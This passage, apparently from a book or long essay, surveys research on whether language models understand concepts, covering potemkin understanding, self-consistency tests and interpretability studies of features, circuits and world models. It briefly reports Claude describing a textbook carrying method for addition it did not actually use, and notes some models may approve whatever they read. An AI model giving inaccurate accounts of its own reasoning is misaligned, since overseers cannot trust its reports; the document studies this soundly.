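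Changing the task can also separate models that score almost the same on ordinary questions. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to work out what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.12 percent of the original problems and Gemini 3 Pro on 99.10 percent. On altered versions, the study's measure of robustness was −19.52 for GPT-5.2 and +0.25 for Gemini, where a negative value means a loss. The models also had to predict which error would occur when an input was chosen to make a program fail. Gemini was right 48.56 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 14.77 percent, and GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, 71.95 percent. These figures may partly reflect how readily each model expects an error. Still, GPT-5.2 depended far more than Gemini on the usual form of the problem, and the scores on the original problems did not show this.

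### Answers that have to fit together

A tester can also ask many different questions whose answers constrain one another. If a model puts Ann's birth before Bob's, Bob's before Carl's and Carl's before Ann's, at least one answer must be wrong, and the tester can know this without looking up a single date. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models about all the pairs in sets of dates and places. They then put the items in an order that fitted the model's answers as well as possible, and counted the answers that still pointed backwards. For N items, the inconsistency score is

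backward answers / [N(N − 1)/2].

Five people make ten pairs, so two backward answers give a score of 20 percent.

No model was consistent throughout. On one set of ancient dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5 percent, GPT-4o 13.7 percent and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 57.1 percent. But GPT-4o never contradicted itself on the positions of American cities. A model can therefore be consistent on one subject but not on another, and testing GPT-4o only on cities would not have revealed its inconsistency on dates.

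### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, yet teachers take a good mark as evidence that a student understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption that justifies this, which is that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

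Their framework starts with all the texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, whether right or wrong. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

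In words, any person who gets every keystone question right has understood the concept.

Suppose that people misunderstand the ABAB rhyme scheme in only two ways. Some think it means rhyming couplets, and others think that the first line rhymes with the fourth and the second with the third. The last row of the table adds a misunderstanding that no person has. It combines the correct definition with the belief that "out" rhymes with "soft".

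| Interpretation | Does ABAB mean that lines 1 and 3 rhyme, and lines 2 and 4? | Is "cat, dog, hat, log" ABAB? | Is "cat, hat, dog, log" ABAB? | Is "out, sky, soft, high" ABAB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Couplets | No | No | Yes | No |
| First with fourth, second with third | No | No | No | No |
| A model's odd reading | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For people, the definition is a keystone by itself, because anyone who gets it right also answers the other three questions correctly. The model gets the definition right but fails the last question. When a model answers every keystone question correctly and still has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the story about the Russian minister Potemkin.

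They conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for models if models can interpret a concept in the same ways as people, so that F_l, the set of possible interpretations for models, equals F_h, the set for people. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The test would still be valid if models misunderstood concepts in ways people don't, as long as each misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question.

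In that case, a model that gets 95 percent of one sample of exam questions right should still get about 95 percent of another sample of the same kind. But the doctor's patients are not a sample of exam questions. When a newly qualified colleague has passed a medical licensing exam, people infer that the colleague can treat patients, and a model's pass would no longer justify the same inference.

### Defining a concept and using it

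To find out whether models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time.

The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In classification, a model says whether an example fits the concept. In generation, it writes an example of the concept that meets extra constraints. In editing, it changes an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong for concepts it has defined correctly.

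| Task | Average potemkin rate | Raw share of wrong answers | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | About 27% | DeepSeek-R1, 0.47 | Qwen2-VL, 0.66 |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.23 | Qwen2-VL, 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 0.52 |

The classification figure is twice the error rate. The researchers doubled it because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so 1 stands for guessing and 0 for a perfect score. The models therefore got roughly 27 percent of the classifications wrong. That is a poor result for a system that has just given the correct definition, but much better than a system with no idea what the concept means would do.

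GPT-4o tried to rhyme "soft" with "out" in a poem, but when asked afterwards whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. This doesn't fit neatly into the framework, where an interpretation gives each text one label. GPT-4o in effect treated the rhyme as valid when it wrote the poem and as invalid when it judged the words, so no single function f describes both responses. In this case, the model seems to lack a settled interpretation rather than have a wrong one.

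To measure how common this is, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the text was an example. The incoherence score is again twice the rate of disagreement, so a score of 1 means a model's later judgement matched the original request no more often than chance. The average across nine models was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each disagreed with itself in about three cases out of ten. The scores for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were only 0.03 and 0.04.

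DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in about 2 percent of cases, but it misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples and failed more than half of the editing questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about fifteen times as often but did better at both generation and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute potemkins partly to incoherence, which fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude. DeepSeek-R1's errors seem more likely to come from a stable misunderstanding, which would seldom have shown up when it was asked to check its own examples.

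A second procedure needed no human labels. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected its answer. The average rate was 0.62 on the same scale, where guessing gives 1. The researchers call this a lower bound because whenever a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, while wrong answers that it accepts go uncounted. This reasoning depends on each question being clear and every mistake concerning the concept. A model might reject a right answer because its question was ambiguous or because it miscounted generations.

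The larger weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and the rhyme case is convincing. But other tasks were much harder. One was to create a game with nine possible outcomes, no repeated numbers and a specified number of *Pareto optimal* outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. An economics student could define and understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake in that puzzle. All seven models came out before GPT-5, so the failure rates may be much lower today.

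### Models that judge their own work

A follow-up by Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested newer models. It measures *generator-evaluator agreement*, which is how often a model judges that its own output meets the criterion it had to meet when producing it. This agreement matters when someone asks a model to check its own diagnosis, because the model's verdict is hard to interpret if it applies one idea of preeclampsia when it answers and another when it checks.

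Mancoridis and Hitzig used twelve types of test. In one, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve it. In another, it gives an answer with a deliberately flawed explanation and then judges the explanation. In a third, it lists attributes of an example and later checks whether the example has them. They ran 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

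Because some tests are easier to pass by luck, they adjusted each rate of agreement for chance:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

A model that agrees with itself on 90 percent of yes-or-no judgements gets an adjusted score of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.8. On average, the models scored 0.89 when they judged a single valid example of their own, but only 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. Random sampling explains little of the disagreement. When the researchers reran 200 of the tests five times each, 92 percent of runs gave the usual result for that test. A model that rejects its own work tends to reject it again. A doctor could therefore see the same contradiction each time she repeated both questions, but see none if she repeated only one of them.

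Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared agreement with *mistake vulnerability*, which is how often a model reproduces clinical errors that physicians have confirmed as errors. For each of 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they had the vulnerability Y, the accuracy A on related exam questions and the adjusted agreement C. They fitted the equation

log[Y/(1 − Y)] = b₀ + b₁A + b₂C

to the average relation among these quantities. Their estimate of b₂ was 1.116. If agreement rises by 0.1 and accuracy stays the same, the odds of reproducing a mistake rise by about 12 percent. A model that reproduced 30 percent of the mistakes would then reproduce about 32 percent.

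The 440 pairs come from only ten models, so the evidence for this link is much weaker than it would seem from the number of pairs. If the analysis accounts for similarities between pairs that share a concept but not between pairs that share a model, the probability of a link this strong arising by chance is less than one in a million. If it accounts for both, the probability is 3.6 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the usual method underestimates uncertainty when there are few groups. A common correction for having only ten models would raise it to nearly 7 percent.

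The link almost disappears when concepts are compared within a single model. The estimate of b₂ falls to 0.147, with a standard error more than twice as large. So the result could at most help a hospital choose among models.

Much of the link also comes from a single test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete justification and can then endorse it. Without this test, the link weakens substantially. The researchers note a similar pattern in many of the confirmed mistakes about *triage*, the sorting of patients by urgency, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning or a reason to seek urgent help. Perhaps models that accept incomplete justifications make such mistakes more often, and consistency in general has little to do with it. Some models may also tend to approve whatever they read, which would raise their agreement scores even if they had no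 stable grasp of the concepts. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

These doubts are about whether consistency makes models worse. The data don't support the opposite assumption, that the more consistent of two equally accurate models is the safer choice.

### Whether a failure shows a lack of understanding

The potemkin results depend on treating a definition as a keystone, and a definition may be an especially poor one for a language model. Textbooks and websites repeat the definition of a haiku thousands of times, so a model can learn it as a piece of text. Pupils can do this too, and few teachers would credit a pupil with understanding the quadratic formula before seeing the pupil use it.

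Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. They simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This suggests that the errors were spread across many concepts of which the models had a partial command, so a few extra questions can't guarantee that later answers will be correct. If a model had instead fully understood 45 percent of the concepts and guessed on the rest, it would have got about 72 percent of all classifications right, which is close to the real average, but the stricter keystones would have produced much larger gains. A model that guesses gets five in a row right only once in 32 attempts, so five correct answers about a concept would nearly always mean that the model understood it, and its accuracy on further questions about such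 concepts would be about 98 percent.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the finding about rhymes but reject the name "Potemkin". A Potemkin village has nothing behind its painted fronts, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the faulty rhyme. People who can explain a task can usually also perform it and check the result, so a teacher can test one ability and infer the others. Queloz and Beckmann think that a language model, which runs many mechanisms in parallel, can have one of these abilities without the others. They add that one can't tell from the failure alone whether the model lacked a suitable method or had one that was unused, misapplied or overruled. For example, one network trained on taxi routes made impossible turns even though it contained an accurate street map.

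A model's explanations can also be better or worse than its actions. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models improve the performance of compiled programs and choose settings for training neural networks, and explain their choices. In the setting where the models could observe little of what determined the result, the success rate of their actions was 31 percentage points higher than that of their explanations. Where they could observe more, it was 30 points lower. The study compared only two settings, so something other than what the models could observe may have caused the difference, and the estimated swing of 61 points could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 91. But on this evidence, the doctor can't take a good explanation of preeclampsia as proof of a good diagnosis, or the reverse.

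A more general defence of models relies on the distinction between *competence*, a system's underlying capacity, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, and a student who cheats may pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers readily use this distinction to explain away a model's successes but seldom to explain its failures. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the tendency to treat every failure as a lack of competence, because this overlooks other things that can go wrong in a test.

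A task can make demands that are irrelevant to the ability it tests. Researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the sentences. Answering a question about grammar is a different skill from following the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a model that couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format, although the probabilities it gave to the possible continuations may have shown the relevant competence.

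Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. In one study of sentences with clauses nested inside each other, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model can also fail because it has too little computation. An experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal computation, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more steps. A tester who had stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense. In ordinary use, a low limit on the length of a model's reasoning can have the same effect.

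It isn't always clear which demands are irrelevant. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

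This kind of reply could excuse any failure, since every test makes some demand besides the one of interest. It is convincing only when researchers can name the obstacle, remove it and see performance recover, as Lampinen did with his examples. The same standard applies to the potemkin results. If GPT-4o wrote good ABAB verse once it had room to draft and revise, that would be evidence that its bad rhyme came from a shortage of computation. That explanation would fail if it still rhymed "out" with "soft".

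Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is denying that a model is competent because it reaches its answers in a way that people don't. Like Block, they accept methods unlike a person's, but not a giant table of stored answers. Potemkin understanding isn't an example of this bias, even though it defines a failure by comparison with how people misunderstand. A potemkin is a wrong answer, so a model that reasoned in a nonhuman way but classified every haiku correctly would have none.

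If the doctor's model recognises gallstones only when she lists the findings in a certain format, it may well have the competence to diagnose them, but it will still misdiagnose patients whose notes she types differently. Knowing why it fails helps her. She can change the format or give the model more time to reason, but she can't fix the problem from her chat window if the model never learned the concept.

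## Studies of what happens inside the model

When her model gives a wrong answer, the doctor can't tell whether it lacks a sound method or has one that it didn't use. She also can't tell whether a right answer came from a sound method. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what computation a trained network performs, can sometimes find out by reading and changing the model's internal numbers.

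### How researchers find features and circuits

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. The final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

A *feature* is a pattern in this list that goes with a particular concept. Researchers usually treat it as a direction, meaning a set of weights that they can use to calculate how strongly the concept is present. Suppose the list had only two numbers and the direction for "pregnancy" were (0.6, 0.8). If the list were (3, 4), the strength of the feature would be

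0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so examining single neurons is a poor way to find concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the activity of many neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*.

One way to find a direction is to record the list whenever the concept is present, average the recordings, and subtract the average over all occasions. Another is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the list. Both methods require researchers to choose the concept in advance. In a third method, which does not require this, researchers train a second network to imitate the first, with only a few of its units active at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers label them by reading the texts that activate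 them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such a network with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

They then traced which features activated which others between the question and the answer. The resulting diagram is called an *attribution graph*. It can reveal a *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

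A feature may correlate with a concept without affecting the model's answer, so researchers also intervene on features. They suppress a feature, amplify it, or replace its value with the one it had for another question (*patching*). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form.

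Interventions can also test a chain of steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only stored the pairing of Dallas with Austin would have been very unlikely to give that answer.

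These graphs leave a lot out. The replacement network only approximates the original, and the researchers fill the gap with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens, without explaining them. They group related features by hand. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. So the published cases show how the model handled particular questions, but not how often it works that way.

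### Numbers as angles

The clearest example of a general procedure comes from the small network in the first section that seemed to have memorised its table of sums. It was learning modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Queloz and Beckmann recount that a researcher went on holiday and left the training running. Afterwards, the researchers found that the network could do sums it had never seen, and it had also become simpler inside.

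In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does this. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 hours to 8 o'clock, the network would add 210 degrees to 240 and get 450, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the angle for 3 o'clock.

The network then turns the angle back into a number. It can score each candidate number by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the total. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could make one of them score highest. The network avoids this by adding the numbers on several circles that turn at different speeds and combining the scores. The table shows the scores for 8 + 7 on the ordinary clock and on a circle that turns five times as fast.

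| Candidate answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 or 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The fast circle separates 3 clearly from its neighbours but only barely from 8 and 10, which the slow circle rules out. Together, the two circles give 3 twice the score of the next-highest numbers.

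Repeating the training sums could not have revealed the change in this network, because it answered them correctly both when it had memorised them and after it had learned the procedure. Researchers detected the change by testing the network on new sums, and identified the procedure by inspecting the network's internals.

### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

The modular-addition network was trained only on that task, which might explain its tidy method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar method in Llama-3.1-8B, the general-purpose model that answers "February" when asked which month comes eight months after June.

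The model adds months with its ordinary machinery for adding numbers. The researchers had reason to expect that it would add them on a circle of twelve, as on a clock, because models are known to store months that way. The ordinary machinery also uses circles, but they repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. On the circle of 5, a total of 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 2 rules out 9 and 19 because they are odd, and the circle of 20 separates 14 from 4.

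The main evidence came from patching. When the researchers inserted the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14. It gave the expected number in over 60 percent of cases, including some where its answer was 100 too high (114), and it never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers under patching, so at this point the model had computed a total but not yet the month.

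The 28 neurons that do most of this computation make up about 0.2 percent of the neurons in their part of one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons there instead cut it only to 86 percent. Most of the errors in the second test came from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons used to add large numbers.

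Queloz and Beckmann describe this circuit as a truly general and reliable algorithm, which seems too strong a description of the whole process. Llama answered only 82 percent of the month questions correctly, even when the interval was no longer than a year. Most of its errors came when the count ran past December. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching recovered the right total in 63 percent of cases. Llama had often added correctly, then failed at a later step that turns totals into months. Feucht and colleagues didn't examine that step, and they caution that other models may use different mechanisms.

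Researchers disagree about whether to call such machinery a procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studied the closely related Llama-3-8B and concluded that it does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each apply to a limited range of numbers. For addition, six of the model's *attention heads*, the parts that move information between tokens, were enough to reproduce nearly all of its behaviour when combined with all the layers of neurons that process information within each token.

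The disagreement is partly about whether to look at single neurons or sets of them. A neuron that responds to even totals is a crude rule by itself, but a set of neurons that respond to totals at the right regular intervals can together pick out any total up to 100. Checking whether the same parts work when the problem looks different is a better test of generality. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared bare sums, computer code and word problems in three Llama models. A shared circuit was both necessary and sufficient for arithmetic in all three forms. This is evidence against the models using a separate trick for each format, although it doesn't show that the shared rules cover all numbers.

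### Rough rules and a mistaken explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 is less elegant. As the first section described, one pathway estimates a total of about 92 and another works out that the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be fairly rough, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85, the wrong answer. Queloz and Beckmann use the term *heuristic exclusion fallacy* for denying that a model understands just because part of its method is this rough.

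When researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method that schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the model had used a different one. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned separately how to add.

This single example from an older model shows that a correct answer and a correct explanation can come from different parts of a network, though it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their methods. If the doctor asks her model why it diagnosed preeclampsia, it may give a textbook account that is right about the disease but wrong about how the model reached its diagnosis.

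### An actor's name and an unspoken diagnosis

Inspecting the film-review classifier described earlier, which used actors' names as cues, produced evidence against understanding. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that detected an actor's name and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review.

A tester could also have found this dependence without looking inside the model, by swapping names at random. But the inspection showed which cue to change. This is useful when there are thousands of possible cues.

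A more encouraging study used the case of the doctor's patient. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku her symptoms and test results and had it complete a sentence with the one other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt.

Queloz and Beckmann report that the graph showed the model reaching "visual disturbances" by first identifying the disease and then recalling its other symptoms. The patient's details activated a group of preeclampsia features, along with weaker features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. The preeclampsia features then activated features for the symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. The model could have reached the same answer without identifying the disease, because words like "gestation" and "headache" often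 occur with "visual disturbances" in medical texts.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile duct problem. If the model had gone straight from the words to the symptom, suppressing these features should have made little difference. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model used the diagnosis to choose the symptom.

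It is unclear how the model arrived at preeclampsia. The preeclampsia features might respond to the whole pattern of findings, or mainly to pregnancy and high blood pressure. If they respond mainly to those two, the model would have used a shortcut to reach the diagnosis and sound medical knowledge only afterwards. Researchers could test this with the pregnant patient from the section on probability, whose pain comes from gallstones and whose high blood pressure is long-standing. If the preeclampsia features still dominated, the shortcut would be the better explanation.

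### The taxi-route dispute

The most detailed disagreement about what answers reveal concerns a model of Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through the borough's 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a starting point and a destination, then directions such as "north" or "southwest". The networks were not given a map. One set of routes contained shortest paths, another near-shortest paths and a third random walks.

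All three networks almost always proposed a legal turn, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. But Vafa and colleagues argued that legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

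They therefore devised stricter tests. In the *compression test*, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. Anyone with a map would allow the same continuations after both routes. The network trained on random walks passed in about half of the cases, and the other two networks passed in a tenth or less.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one. When they gave the networks a 1 percent chance of a forced random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk network did much better on this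 test, but only 51 percent of its routes were valid when, three quarters of the time, the researchers made it take the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. Their paper is a preprint from September with no journal or conference listed, so it may not have been peer reviewed. Two of its three authors also wrote the philosophical paper that relies on it, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

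The researchers found a feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal numbers, for nearly every intersection. From these numbers, they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. To check that the network used these features, they "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the feature for its real position and adding the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that was right for the false position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8 percent of trials when the researchers inserted a random intersection instead.

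The network also represented the streets, though the evidence is less complete. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 percent of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3 percent. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers disabled this encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

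Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. The features for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal space, so they overlap. The taxi typically started 9 moves from its destination in training, but 32 moves away in the harder test. When the taxi had travelled far and still had far to go, the signal for its true position became weak. The feature for another intersection could then take over, and the network made a turn that would have been legal at that intersection.

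Most of these confusions were harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar features. When the network mistook one for another, it usually still made a legal turn and could then recover using its record of recent positions.

This account also changes how to interpret the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network internally represented the same, correct intersection after both routes. The network made its errors later, on the continuations, which were long and unlike its training.

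They then repaired the position signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, which eliminated about two thirds of the failures. On their version of the detour test, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A weak position signal therefore explains some of the network's failures on these tests. Most remained after this repair, though a better one might fix some of them.

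The faithful map belongs only to the random-walk network. The next table gives the results for the three original networks.

| | Shortest paths | Near-shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Street connections recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
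| Success despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The inspection of the first two networks supports Vafa and colleagues. The shortest-path network gave nearly perfect directions on ordinary trips, but probing found little sign of a map inside it, though a probe can miss a map that is there. Someone using the behavioural tests to choose among the three networks would have picked the one with the good map, but would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why it failed.

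The two groups also mean different things by recovering a map. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered the map if its output allows all and only the valid routes, so a network that contains an accurate map but sometimes misuses it fails. Beckmann and colleagues care about what the network has learned and how it uses it. Both groups agree that the random-walk network can't be relied on for detours, but they disagree about whether its errors show that it lacks a coherent map. The teleporting experiment is strong evidence that it has one.

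### Definitions based on mechanisms

Philosophers have started to define understanding in terms of such findings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) begin with the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | A feature that brings together different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
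| State-of-the-world understanding | Links between features that represent facts | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled understanding | A compact circuit that replaces many stored facts | The modular-addition circuit |

In this scheme, the links between preeclampsia and its symptoms seem to belong to the second tier. They are specific to one disease, so finding them is little evidence of how the model would handle another. The addition circuits come closer to the third tier, because one mechanism covers many cases. Higher tiers don't replace lower ones, so a single model can use a circuit for one question and a memorised phrase for the next.

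The tiers classify what a model contains. That isn't enough, because the taxi network contained an accurate map and still took illegal turns. In September 2026 Queloz and Beckmann therefore proposed a definition that also covers how the model uses what it contains. Under their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates *sound circuitry* and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states match the subject's parts and dependencies, and its computations use that match in a way that would give correct answers.

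A model can therefore fall short in several ways. It may lack sound circuitry, as the shortest-path network seems to largely lack a map of Manhattan. The circuitry may exist but stay inactive, or it may be applied to the wrong thing, as when the taxi network used its map from the wrong position. Cruder mechanisms may also outweigh it. One study found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

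The paper separates the *depth* of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its circuitry is) from its *hold* (how reliably that circuitry governs the answers). A model with deep understanding and a weak hold may make as many mistakes as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold. The first would need better coordination, while the second would need to learn more.

Under this definition, a model that retrieved its replies from a giant table wouldn't understand, even if it were perfectly reliable, because retrieving an entry doesn't use any dependencies in the subject. Block would agree with that result, but Searle would reject the definition because he would say that sound circuitry is still only a program.

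The definition, like the distinction between competence and performance, can be used to excuse any failure, unless researchers find the circuitry that works correctly, strengthen it and see the errors disappear. Rai and colleagues (2025) did this with models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. Amplifying the more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent on some tasks.

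Soundness is also a matter of degree, and the definition includes no threshold for it. Llama's adder gets most totals right, but the later step turns many of them into the wrong month. One could say that Llama understands addition but has a poor grasp of the calendar, or that it partly understands how to count months. The definition requires a stated task and range of cases, and changing either can change the verdict.

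### More than one circuit for the same task

Finding one circuit doesn't show that a model always uses it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues studied a simple task in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The searches found sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4 percent of the network. Using either set alone, the model chose the right name every time, yet the sets shared only 96 connections. If the model had a single circuit for this task, the second search should have found most of it again.

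In further searches, the researchers found 20 such sets, and the overlap among them kept shrinking. One set had only three connections, but none was essential, because they could exclude any one of them and still find another set that worked.

It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a model doesn't understand a case just because a known circuit is inactive. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *localisation fallacy*. A hospital that monitored only one circuit for diagnosing preeclampsia might raise false alarms whenever the model reached the diagnosis by another sound method.

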